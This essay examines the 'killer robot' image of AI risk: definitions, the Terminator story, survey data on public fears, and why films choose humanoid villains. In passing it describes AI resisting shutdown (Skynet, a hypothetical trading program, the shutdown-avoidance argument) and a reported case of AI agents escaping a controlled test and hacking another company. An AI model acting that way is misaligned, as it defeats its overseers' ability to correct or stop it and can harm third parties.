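# Killer humanoid robots and the public picture of AI risk

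## What people mean by killer robots

People use "killer robot" to mean three different things. In films and novels, it usually means a human-shaped machine that rebels and hunts people down. Diplomats and arms-control campaigners use it for a weapon that picks its own targets after an army deliberately switches it on. Headline writers sometimes stretch it to cover an ordinary factory robot that has accidentally struck or crushed a worker.

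These cases differ mainly in whose purpose the killing serves. An army wants its weapon to kill. When a factory robot kills someone, neither the robot nor anyone else intended it. Only the machines in the stories have aims of their own that set them against the people who built them. The killer-robot picture comes from these stories: human-shaped machines turn on people of their own accord and physically attack them. It appears in discussions of the dangers of artificial intelligence as well as in films.

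### AI, robots and bodies

Artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to define, partly because intelligence is. Researchers have proposed more than seventy definitions of intelligence, according to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a review of how the English-speaking West imagines AI. The Society, Britain's academy of sciences, adopts the philosopher Margaret Boden's loose definition of intelligence as "the sorts of things that minds can do". AI then means getting machines to do some of those things. Much of it is software with no body. A chatbot, for example, runs on computers in a data centre and acts on the world through text.

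The international standards organisation, ISO (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves around, handles objects or positions them. "Actuated" means that motors, hydraulics or something similar drive it. "Autonomy" means that it does its intended task based on what it senses, without a person stepping in, and a modest degree is enough. A welding arm bolted to a factory floor is therefore a robot, though it may contain little that anyone would call AI, while a chatbot is not, because it has no moving parts.

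A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs. The draft revision of the same vocabulary, ISO (2025), is stricter and requires a head and human-like movement. Embodiment is a much broader term for having a physical body that can act in the world, so self-driving cars and drones are embodied too.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot readily correct or stop them. The systems do not need physical bodies. A trading program that kept moving money after its owners ordered it to stop, and that they could not shut down, would fit the definition as well as a robot with a gun.

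### Weapons and accidents

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments use a definition along these lines. According to the ICRC (2026), a person activates the weapon, then readings from its surroundings and a generalised target profile trigger the strikes. That person therefore does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when.

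A weapon is autonomous because of what it does, whatever its shape. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) observes that the name may bring to mind a robot soldier. Many military drones fall outside the definition because a remote operator chooses the target and decides to fire. Some autonomous weapons use no AI. For example, a ship's defensive gun could meet the definition with fairly simple software that opens fire whenever radar detects something with the speed and heading of an incoming missile.

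Campaigners have embraced the name "killer robots." Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) uses it as a synonym for autonomous weapons, and one coalition calls itself Stop Killer Robots. But the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* opens by stressing that these weapons are not science fiction. Separating them from fiction is difficult, however. The scholars Watts and Bode, quoted in Curtin's *Apocalypse Delayed*, describe references to the *Terminator* films as "ubiquitous" in both the study and the popular imagination of such weapons.

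The diplomacy concerns present-day weapons. *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that 163 states at the UN General Assembly backed a call to negotiate rules in October 2026, while the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. A treaty conference in Geneva the following month produced no mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews reports that the delegates agreed to continue work for another two years.

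The ICRC warns of a possible loss of human control over the use of force, which can be confused with the loss of control that worries AI researchers. The ICRC is concerned that people will hand a decision to a machine, whether or not the machine ever defies them. An autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person may be working as its designers intended.

Industrial robots can hurt people by accident, without any military purpose or rebellion. In certain positions, which engineers call singularities, a robot arm's joints line up so that one of them would have to turn extremely fast to keep the robot's hand moving at a steady speed. ISO notes that an arm passing near such a position can reach high speeds that its operator does not expect. The arm could badly hurt someone within reach even while following its program. The protections are ordinary safety measures: devices that limit how far the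 arm can travel, and a safeguarded space around it.

### The *Terminator* story

The usual reference point for the rebelling machine is James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), along with its sequel *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). In the back-story, the United States gives a computer network called Skynet command of its nuclear forces. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware, and its alarmed operators try to switch it off. It responds by launching missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back. Robots then hunt the survivors through the ruins. When the human resistance starts to win, Skynet sends a human-looking assassin back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born. The first film begins at this point.

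In the Terminator story, most of the killing happens in a nuclear war, before the robots start hunting the survivors. The second film opens with the line "3 billion human lives ended on August 29th, 1997", quoted in Den of Geek's *The Brilliance of the Terminator 2*. The war killed all 3 billion, about half of the people then alive.

Human-shaped robots play a small part even in the later slaughter. In *Terminator*, the prose outline for the first film, Cameron (1982) gives the hunting mainly to patrol machines, which are armed vehicles two storeys high on tank treads, with aircraft overhead. The Terminator has a human form so that it can get past the resistance's sentries. It is a cyborg, a metal machine under living skin, and the resistance uses dogs to detect it. It carries out the orders of Skynet, the computer that sent it and the rebel in the story. In these two films, Skynet has essentially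 no body and does its greatest harm with weapons that humans built and connected to it.

The outline also differs from the finished story in the computer's motive. In its account of the war, nobody tries to shut the computer down; it concludes that humans are obsolete. EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* connects the film's setting with the spread of computers in the mid-1980s and with President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles.

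People tend to remember the film for its robots and forget that Skynet also starts a nuclear war. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report meant to clear up misconceptions about AI for policymakers, summarises the film without mentioning the war and says only that Skynet sends killer robots to chase crowds and gun them down.

### From Frankenstein to film

Stories about artificial servants are far older than cinema, and in the earliest ones the servants mostly obey. The Royal Society's history of them begins with Homer's *Iliad*, in which golden attendants faithfully serve the smith-god Hephaestus. In other Greek legends, Hephaestus also made Talos, a bronze giant that patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates. The Society rightly calls Talos the first killer robot, but he was guarding the island, which makes him closer to a modern autonomous weapon than to the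 Terminator.

Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) set the standard form for stories about a creature that turns on its maker. Her monster is made of flesh, but the pattern carried over to machines so readily that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

A century later, the Czech writer Karel Čapek imagined a workforce of artificial people rather than a single creature. His play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920 and first staged in January 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed to their lords. In the play, an island factory makes artificial workers so cheap that the whole world comes to depend on them. They revolt and exterminate humanity, sparing one man because he works with his hands as they do. Čapek's robots are not mechanical either. The factory makes them from a synthetic living substance, with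 vats for the livers and spinning bobbins for the nerves, and visitors mistake them for people. Some critics at the time understandably took the play as a satire on capitalism, since it shows labourers rising against their employers.

The popular image of robots as metal came from film. Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* put a human-shaped metal machine on screen in 1927, and Cameron's cyborg later combined the two traditions by covering a machine like Lang's with flesh like that of Čapek's robots. The television series *Westworld* has since retold the story of the robot revolt with robots that, like Čapek's, pass for human.

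Fiction has long imagined intelligent machines in other ways too. Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) has an AI that runs on a mainframe computer, and Iain M. Banks wrote a series of novels about a society under the care of benevolent AIs called Minds. The taste for hostile machines is also partly regional. Japanese fiction more often shows intelligent machines as friends or tools, according to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which gives the example of Doraemon, a robot cat.

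### Possible, plausible and probable

People arguing about killer robots often confuse "possible", "plausible" and "probable", which sound alike. Something is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible, in the sense used here, if it forms a coherent story, with each event giving a reason for the next. It is probable if, given the evidence, it is likely to happen.

Suppose a friend is forty minutes late for dinner and doesn't answer her phone. It is possible that she has locked herself in a bank vault. It is plausible that she quarrelled with her manager, walked out, left her phone on the desk and, still angry, boarded the wrong train, which a novelist could use. It is probable that the traffic is bad, though that would hardly make a story.

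Skynet's war is plausible in this sense because the computer has a motive and the means to act on it, and every disaster follows from the one before. That does not make the war probable. Cameron chose the events, so the way they fit together is evidence of his skill as a storyteller, not of how real computers behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for the tendency to overrate scenarios that make good stories and underrate those that do not. It would also be a mistake to consider a scenario improbable just because someone has made a film of it.

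Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and in simple cases the two can be multiplied. A one in ten chance of breaking a £50 vase this year comes to an average loss of £5. A one in ten thousand chance of a fire that destroys a £200,000 house comes to £20, so the fire is the larger risk even though it is a thousand times less likely. Multiplication is a cruder guide when the harm is the death of most of humanity, because such a loss can't be averaged over many repetitions. Even so, neither the severity of the harm nor a general sense that it is unlikely is enough to settle whether killer robots are a serious risk. That also requires an estimate of how unlikely the harm is.

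Eden complains that press articles illustrated with the Terminator's face confuse the argument about AI, and the Royal Society warns that too many humanoid images may contribute to misinformed debate. Both complaints depend on facts that can be checked. How often do people think of murderous humanoids when they think about AI, and how often of lost jobs or faked videos? Why do film-makers keep giving the enemy a human body, and why would a vivid scene seem likely? Do people who watch such films come away with different beliefs about real machines? Would an AI that meant harm, or a person using one, have any good reason to build a two-legged robot? If better-supported dangers exist, does the robot distract the public from them or draw attention to them, and what would get people to consider them?

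## How common the killer-robot picture is

Critics of the killer-robot picture usually assume that it dominates the way people think about AI. Whether they are right depends on what "dominates" means. Almost everyone may recognise the story of a robot that hunts people, but far fewer may mention it when a pollster asks what could go wrong with AI. Someone who is terrified of killer robots may also think an attack is very unlikely. Newspapers can print a picture of a killer robot above a story about harmless AI, whatever their readers believe.

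Recognising the killer-robot story, mentioning it unprompted, worrying about it, thinking it likely, and seeing it in films and the news are five different things. Surveys provide some evidence on the first four, but pollsters hardly ever ask about human-shaped robots that attack people. They ask about related ideas, such as computers that become more powerful than humans or robots that become conscious. Even these broader ideas tend to rank below more ordinary ones, such as lost jobs and faked videos.

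### Recognising the story

Several years before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people through an online panel chosen to represent the UK population. They showed respondents who had heard of AI eight short statements about what it might do, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked which ones they had come across in the media or in conversation.

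The statement closest to *The Terminator*, which the researchers labelled "Uprising", came third, with 44% recognising it. More people had heard that AI might replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising (55%), or that it might make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us (53%).

The full wording of the Uprising statement is "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." It mentions no robots, bodies or violence. Someone might reasonably have said yes to it after reading about a computer beating a chess champion, while someone who knew *The Terminator* well might not have connected it with the film. The 44% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people know the killer-robot story, and the true share is probably much higher. If a pollster asked about the killer-robot picture directly, it would be more likely to rank first on recognition than on any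 other measure.

### What people mention unprompted

Before showing people the eight statements, Cave and colleagues asked them how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 (25%) mentioned robots. One answer, "scary robots", gave the paper its title. According to the abstract, a quarter of people thought AI "meant robots", which is slightly stronger than the count supports. Someone can mention robots without thinking that all AI is robotic, and the robots they have in mind may not be human-shaped or dangerous. A larger group, 42%, described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions.

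Only 14 of the 622 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a film about a robot boy who wants his adoptive mother to love him, perhaps because its title repeats the words of the question. Two named *The Terminator*. The researchers sensibly draw no conclusions about the influence of fiction from so few answers, since people can pick up a picture from films without naming them. But with only two mentions, *The Terminator* had very low salience, meaning how readily something comes to mind.

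*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), a more recent American study, began by asking the same question of 330 people chosen to match the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Software grouped their descriptions of AI by similarity of wording. The largest group, with 132 people, described a system that finds patterns and makes predictions. Another 81 described a human-like companion, 76 a force that would disrupt jobs and society, and 41 an assistant that saves time. With only four groups, a few descriptions of robots may be scattered among them, but there were not enough to form a separate group.

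The participants then described their fears in their own words, and the researchers sorted these into themes. Job loss was the most common, mentioned 144 times. Irresponsible use of AI, which covered crime, surveillance and exploitation by companies or governments, came up 66 times, and misinformation came up 55 times. AI becoming uncontrollable was fourth, with 49 mentions, and AI gaining consciousness was much further down, with 19.

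Robots are not among the themes. The list leaves out any theme that fewer than ten people raised, so a handful of participants may have written about robots, and the researchers may have filed other robot answers under a broader heading. But even if every answer about uncontrollable AI, conscious AI and increased global conflict was really about killer humanoid robots, that would make only 85 mentions, compared with 144 for jobs. In the paper's summary, the researchers say that the public fears AI getting out of control, which is true of some people, but they leave out the much more common fear about jobs.

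In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a far larger sample and a less direct question. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." and collected 11,790 usable answers. They sorted most of these into 20 common metaphors, using software and their own reading. Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives came first, with 10% of the answers, just ahead of brains. Robots came fifth, behind search engines and assistants, with 886 answers (8%).

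The robot metaphor became more common over the period, while comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer. The robots in these answers were often harmless, so the increase is not clear evidence of growing fear. Only some had a human shape. One participant compared AI to a humanoid "like the Terminator", and another wrote of a robot that tries to think and has no feelings. The researchers also used software to score each metaphor for warmth, comparing its wording with lists of words that people associate with warmth and coldness. The robot answers were slightly warm on average. The only common metaphor with a cold average was the thief, which people used to accuse AI of stealing artists' work or workers' livelihoods.

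Automatic scores of this kind are imprecise, and the question was about how AI works, not what it might do to us. Someone who fears Skynet could still answer that AI is like a calculator. But the study does show that most people think of other images when they try to explain AI.

Even when asked about human extinction, few British adults mention AI or robots. In the summer of 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI or robots, which it counted together. The estimates were 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

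In an earlier British poll, about 17% of people picked AI and robots from a list. Rethink Priorities suggests the gap may exist because the idea doesn't occur to people until someone mentions it, or because it seems too silly to write down. If embarrassment is the reason, unprompted questions will undercount the killer-robot picture in particular, because it is the version of the danger that sounds most like a film.

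### How much people worry about it

People readily agree that they worry about things they would never have raised themselves. In the American study of fears, extinction was not a separate theme in what participants wrote. Moreira and colleagues later showed them pairs of statements drawn from the views of prominent figures in AI, and asked which they would wish, ten years from now, that society had spent money on. Preventing AI from destroying humanity came sixth out of 40. Oddly, preventing the use of AI to develop new pathogens came 34th, though such pathogens could kill a great many people.

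*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research mainly from North America and Europe, warns that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question. It is safer to compare how the same people rated different worries in one survey than to compare percentages from different polls.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, made one of the few direct comparisons that include robots. In May 2024 they asked 1,330 American adults to rate their concern about eight possible results of AI from 1 (not at all concerned) to 7 (extremely concerned).

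| Possible result | Average concern | Extremely concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Fake photos and audio influence an election | 5.34 | 38% |
| AI calls or messages trick people into giving up personal details | 5.26 | 35% |
| AI threatens a job you trained for and enjoy | 4.56 | 21% |
| Young children learn to read from robot kittens and come to prefer them to people | 4.47 | 23% |
| Robots become sentient or conscious | 4.42 | 22% |
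| Police use predictions to concentrate on certain communities | 4.29 | 20% |
| An AI robot recommends your cancer treatment | 4.27 | 17% |
| Robots care for the elderly | 4.00 | 18% |

Conscious robots came fifth, nearly a full point behind faked election material but close to lost jobs. Slightly more people were extremely concerned about conscious robots than about lost jobs, but more were also not concerned at all (12%, against 10% for jobs). Opinion on conscious robots seems a little more divided, with a substantial minority taking the idea very seriously.

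The word "robot" does not seem to alarm people by itself, since robots that care for the elderly worried participants least. A conscious robot is not necessarily a violent one, either. Some participants may have thought of *The Terminator*, but others may have worried about whether such a machine could suffer, or about having to treat it as a person. Conscious robots worried people about as much as robot kittens did, which suggests that many participants were not thinking of killer robots.

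The British figures from 2019 show a similar order. About 45% of people were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than humans. 51% were concerned about machines replacing the need for humans, and the same share about people coming to prefer the company of AI.

Americans have become more uneasy about AI in general since then. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% are now more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Several 2026 polls give some idea of what worries them. In April, Chapman University asked 1,221 adults about a range of dangers, most of them unrelated to AI, for its annual survey of American fears. Two AI fears reached the top ten, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report. AI's harm to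 politics came third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, and its harm to the economy came seventh, with 49.7%. Corrupt officials and a new world war ranked above both.

The largest figure for a fear resembling Skynet comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. But they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would misuse them.

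Studies using other methods also suggest that misuse by people is a leading concern. In open-ended interviews with Americans in 2026, the polling firm YouGov found that misuse and its prevention was the most emotionally charged topic. The website Clearer Thinking asked people to rate 16 concerns about AI, and they rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control clearly above the rest.

A person who worries about AI acting on its own need not be picturing a robot either. By September 2026 there was real news to worry about. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, which reports a poll from that month, says that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that a researcher at Anthropic, another AI company, had publicly quit over the danger of human extinction. In the poll, 69% of Americans said they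 had followed the news that leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The agents in the hacking case were software, so a reader could find the story frightening without imagining a robot.

### How likely people think it is

Worry and perceived likelihood often differ. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction and how likely they thought each one was. For an act of God, 42% were at least somewhat concerned, but 62% thought it at least somewhat likely to end humanity. For AI, the two figures were nearly equal, at 46% and 44%. AI ranked fifth for concern but near the bottom for likelihood, just ahead of a worldwide inability to have children. Nuclear weapons ranked first for likelihood, at 70%.

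Many people believed in the danger despite its low rank in that list. During the first months of public excitement about ChatGPT, more than two in five Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. But respondents to this poll seem to have been quick to call catastrophes likely, since a quarter of them also thought an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.

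In the 2019 survey, about 30% of Britons thought the Uprising statement, that computers will become more powerful than humans, was likely to come true, and 16% thought it unlikely. It ranked fourth of the eight statements, behind easier daily life (48%), military power from smarter weapons (42%) and the replacement of humans in work and social life (35%). Only about one person in five expected computers more powerful than humans to affect them personally in their lifetime.

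The military statement was that AI might strengthen "our" armed forces by providing smarter weapons. People who thought this likely were predicting that governments would buy better weapons, not that the weapons would rebel, so the result does not support the killer-robot picture. The researchers had classed the statement as a hope, but more people were concerned about it than excited.

Americans are now much surer about jobs. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 71% of 3,488 adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Only 5% expected more. None of these polls measured how likely people thought an attack by human-shaped robots was. People would presumably rate it as less likely than computers becoming more powerful than us, since a robot attack is only one of many things that more powerful computers might lead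 to. But people do not always reason that way, so a pollster would have to check.

### Films and news pictures

Critics of AI coverage are confident that the press overuses killer robots. Cave and colleagues write that British tabloids often illustrate even innocuous stories about AI with the T-800, the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) write in *Position*, a paper about exaggerated claims for AI, that media portrayals tend towards science-fiction images of robots that threaten mankind. Eden also complains that the press overuses the Terminator's face.

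These people follow the coverage closely and may well be right. But the British paper does not give the number of tabloid stories that carried the picture, or the total number of stories. A critic annoyed by a red-eyed skull will remember it and probably forget the dozens of articles illustrated with a laptop, a company logo or a chief executive on a stage. A proper count would start with a sample of AI stories from known outlets and dates, chosen without regard to their pictures. It would then record how many showed a robot, how many of the robots were human-shaped, and how many of those looked threatening. The last step matters because another cliché, the white plastic humanoid shaking hands with a businessman, is not threatening.

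Counts of robots in films need the same care. In *Star Wars*, the human-shaped C-3PO is a fussy translator, and his companion R2-D2 is a squat cylinder on wheels. Even if most film robots were humanoid, that wouldn't show how many of them kill people. A count also doesn't measure how much attention each robot gets, and one widely reprinted image of the Terminator may do more to spread the killer-robot picture than fifty forgotten androids.

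The British survey gives a small reason to doubt that tabloid pictures have spread the story very effectively. People with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than us (39%, against 47% of better-off people). Cave and colleagues found this surprising because the tabloids push the idea so heavily. The evidence is thin, since the statement did not mention robots and the researchers did not report which newspapers people read.

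Killer robots do not dominate people's fears about AI. They rarely come up when Americans and Britons describe AI or its dangers in their own words, and the broader idea of machines turning on us ranks below lost jobs, fakes, scams and human misuse in most of the available comparisons. The claim that killer robots dominate is more believable for recognition and for pictures, because almost anyone can identify the robot from the *Terminator* films, but even there the evidence is mainly impressions. One survey could settle much of this by showing people the T-800, asking whether they recognize it, and then asking how worrying and how likely they find an attack by such machines, the loss of their job, and a faked video of a politician.

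## Why films choose human-shaped enemies

A film about dangerous AI usually needs an opponent that the audience can see and an actor can play, a struggle that people might win, and a climax. A human-shaped robot easily provides all of these, while a faulty program in a bank's computers provides almost none. Film-makers therefore have good reasons to choose the robot, but they have little to do with how likely such robots are to hurt anyone.

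### Putting AI on screen

Chris Noessel, who writes about technology in science fiction, sorted 327 AI characters from films and television between 1927 and 2018 by form. In Sci-fi Interfaces' *Gendered AI* (2019), he reports that many could pass for human. His list favours well-known titles and includes friendly characters as well as killers. He thinks cost partly explains why so many look human. One line of dialogue can tell the audience that an ordinary-looking actor is a robot, while a costume, puppet or digital effect takes money and time. Viewers also read feelings more easily in a human face than in a machine, and most of them want stories about people.

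Some of the reasons for giving machines human form apply to novels as well as films. The Royal Society points out that people think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they tend to imagine other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in human form. Fictional machines also often do human jobs, such as a servant's, so they naturally look like the people who do those jobs. But a novelist can describe what a computer is thinking, while a film-maker has to show something on screen. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, calls this the pressure to embody. He worries that it draws attention away from kinds of intelligence that are harder to show, such as algorithms and computer networks.

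James Cameron set *The Terminator* in the present, and brought in only one thing from the future, to save money. He told the screenwriting teacher Syd Field, in *James Cameron Terminator 2*, that he expected to raise $4 million at most and that setting the whole film in the robots' future would have cost $15 million or more. According to Digital Camera World's *This is how James Cameron used a light meter*, he and his producer thought of it as a low-budget slasher movie and kept the larger back-story off screen so that they could afford to make the film.

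In *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, an interview for the British Film Institute, Cameron recalls the fever dream that inspired the killer, in which a chrome skeleton emerged from a fire. He also says that nuclear war seemed possible to him at the time and, given long enough, even likely. The film keeps that war, the disaster he took seriously, almost entirely off screen. Audiences instead remember the killer robot, which suited a small budget.

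*The Terminator* cost $6.4 million and took more than $78 million at the box office. The Royal Society notes that studios prefer to approve films that resemble earlier successes, and *The Terminator* has had five sequels. According to Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, studios competing with streaming services also want spectacle, which superpowered robots provide.

The director Christopher McQuarrie made the enemy in the last two *Mission: Impossible* films an AI with no body, the Entity, but he still gave it a human follower, Gabriel. The actor Vanessa Kirby, quoted by GamesRadar+, describes Gabriel as a villain working for a bigger villain. In an early version, the Entity appeared on screen as a red, twitching pattern like an eye. Friends and family who saw it compared it to the Eye of Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*, according to Dark Horizons' *McQuarrie Talks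 Changing M:I-7's Entity* (2023), so McQuarrie made it blue. He added a sound for it very late, after another director asked for one.

In the sequel, by contrast, characters kept discussing the Entity before viewers knew what it was, and McQuarrie had to add a new opening to explain it, ScreenCrush reports. Although the threat to the world is software, the climax is a physical fight between two men. The film scholar Tom Gunning describes the scene in *Impossible Reality*: the hero leaps from one old biplane to another, confronts the villain and seizes the device that will destroy the Entity.

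### What the plot leaves out

A climax happens at a particular time and place, so harm that builds up over years makes a poor plot. Suppose a bank's software turns down slightly too many loan applications from one part of a city. After twenty years the district is noticeably poorer, but no single day provides a climax. The Royal Society mentions biased or inaccurate automated decisions, lost privacy and unreliable digital infrastructure as problems that are often hard to turn into compelling stories. Even the end of civilisation can be too slow for a film. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), uses "whimper" for a future in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value.

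Sudden harm is no easier to film if nobody survives to fight back. Skynet's war leaves enough people alive to form a resistance. A more competent Skynet would have killed everyone, leaving no resistance leader for a robot to hunt. Film-makers also like to offer some hope. McQuarrie told Gizmodo that he wanted his films about the Entity to relieve audiences, as *Top Gun* did during the Cold War, by "showing them a way out".

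Conflict makes a story engaging, and it is easiest to stage between two sides that want different things, which leaves little room for failures without a villain. Bostrom imagines someone asking a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine has no grudge, but a screenwriter would probably add one, because resentment gives an actor more to work with than a badly worded instruction does. Paula Murphy, who has written a book about AI in films, told Culture Matters that the AIs she studied are usually self-aware and emotionally complex.

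Writers can break these habits. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, people wait for the fallout from a nuclear war to reach them, with no enemy left to fight. Bostrom names it, along with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, as an exception to the usual happy ending. In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops", which has no robot or villain, people depend on one vast system for everything, and then it fails.

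For Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), Noessel compared the lessons that an audience might reasonably take from films and shows about AI with the recommendations in experts' manifestos and books about the future of AI. Of the 49 recommendations, 22 had a matching story on screen and 27, more than half, had none. Twelve lessons from the screen matched no recommendation, and Noessel suggests that some of those may simply be convenient for the plot. The totals depend on how he read each film, and the recommendations are not forecasts.

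### Good-story bias

Bostrom's argument for good-story bias, in the same paper, starts from the supposition that films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, since much of what people hear about the future comes from entertainment. If so, familiar dramatic scenarios will seem likely, and dull ones will seem far-fetched because we have never seen them played out.

He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no other civilisation to replace it. That may be much more probable than heroes driving off an invasion of robot warriors, but it would be less fun to watch. He recommends giving boring scenarios more credence and dramatic ones less. He adds that this may raise our estimate of the total danger, which makes sense because people tend to survive the dramatic scenarios.

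Cameron's budget and McQuarrie's edits are good evidence that film-makers choose scenarios for reasons other than likelihood. Bostrom assumes, but does not try to prove, that these choices influence which scenarios viewers think are likely. He describes the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous, and he does not say how much viewers should correct for this influence. Someone who already dismisses every danger that sounds like science fiction may need to correct in the opposite direction.

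### Generalizing from fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and reasoning, thinks stories would mislead us even if film-makers had no taste for drama. His 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the website Read the Sequences, describes the mistake of treating events in a story as if they were observed cases.

A careful forecaster spreads belief over many outcomes and gives each a probability. Yudkowsky imagines a novelist doing the same, with a hero who creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword (30% probability), a crowbar (20%), a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge (45%) or something too minor to list (5%). Readers wouldn't finish a novel like that, so an author has to choose one weapon, one hero and one line of events, and must decide even the details he or she knows nothing about.

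A short label such as "*Terminator*" makes all those choices sound like a single idea, but it covers a computer in command of nuclear weapons, a failed attempt to switch it off, a war, a human resistance and robots disguised as people. Any of these could fail to happen, so each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely.

Finally, discussion starts from the label instead of the evidence. Yudkowsky objects that this skips most of the work of narrowing down the possibilities. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely ways for advanced AI to turn out, and each piece of evidence rules out half of those that remain. Eight pieces of evidence cut the list to four, and two more leave only one. Someone who opens by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep humans in capsules, treats one scenario as if it were already among the last four, without the eight pieces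 of evidence needed to justify that.

Starting from a film also affects what people argue about. *The Matrix* suggests a war between two sides, so they ask who would win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of AI people could build, or how much the outcome depends on the starting conditions.

People can treat a film as evidence without believing it. Yudkowsky observes that *Terminator* fans did not hide in fallout shelters on the date of Skynet's war, but that people do respond to talk of very smart AI by asking whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the war had happened on another planet. He once caught himself doing the same thing. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, even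 though Vinge had made that up.

Yudkowsky says that films or Asimov's robots come up first in more than half of his conversations about advanced AI. That may be true of the people he talks to, but hardly anyone in the British survey by Cave and colleagues named *The Terminator* when describing AI. Mentioning Skynet can also be shorthand for a real argument, for example that a computer with a task to finish has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Asking the speaker to restate the point without mentioning a film is an easy way to find out whether there is an argument behind it.

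### What a film appearance proves

A film can still be weak evidence about the future. Yudkowsky accepts that an author's choice deserves some weight, since it may reflect the author's best guess. The weight depends on how much more likely film-makers are to choose a scenario that will come true than one that won't.

If 100,000 scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true, about 100 will come true and 99,900 will not. If film-makers choose one in ten of each kind, they will film about 10 that come true and 9,990 that don't. The share of filmed scenarios that come true is still 1 in 1,000, so learning that a scenario has appeared in a film doesn't change its probability.

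Now suppose film-makers have some foresight and film the true scenarios twice as often. They make 20 films about true scenarios and the same 9,990 about false ones, so 20 out of 10,010 films, or about 2 in 1,000, show a true scenario. The probability has doubled, but the scenario in any given film still has a 99.8% chance of not happening.

The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the film = odds before × (chance of a film if the scenario is true ÷ chance of a film if it is false)

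Here the odds rise from 1:999 to 2:999. For an even chance, film-makers would have to film true scenarios 999 times as often as false ones. If true scenarios tend to be dull and film-makers choose them only half as often as false ones, a scenario's appearance in a film lowers the probability that it is true from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

A long run of films is weaker evidence for the scenario they share than their number suggests, because sequels and imitations are not independent judgements. The five sequels to *The Terminator*, for example, are mainly evidence that the first film made money. If ten film-makers did judge independently, and each was twice as likely to film a true scenario as a false one, the odds would double ten times and a 1 in 1,000 chance would become roughly an even one.

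### Stories as a source of hypotheses

Nobody knows the real ratio, though there are reasons to put it above one. Writers choose premises audiences will find credible, and Cameron wanted his to be "gritty realistic" rather than magical. Some writers do a lot of research, and others get their ideas from scientists. Robohub's *Sci-Fi Dreams* (2017) describes a project in which researchers, mostly in artificial life, suggested ideas for short stories and writers chose among them.

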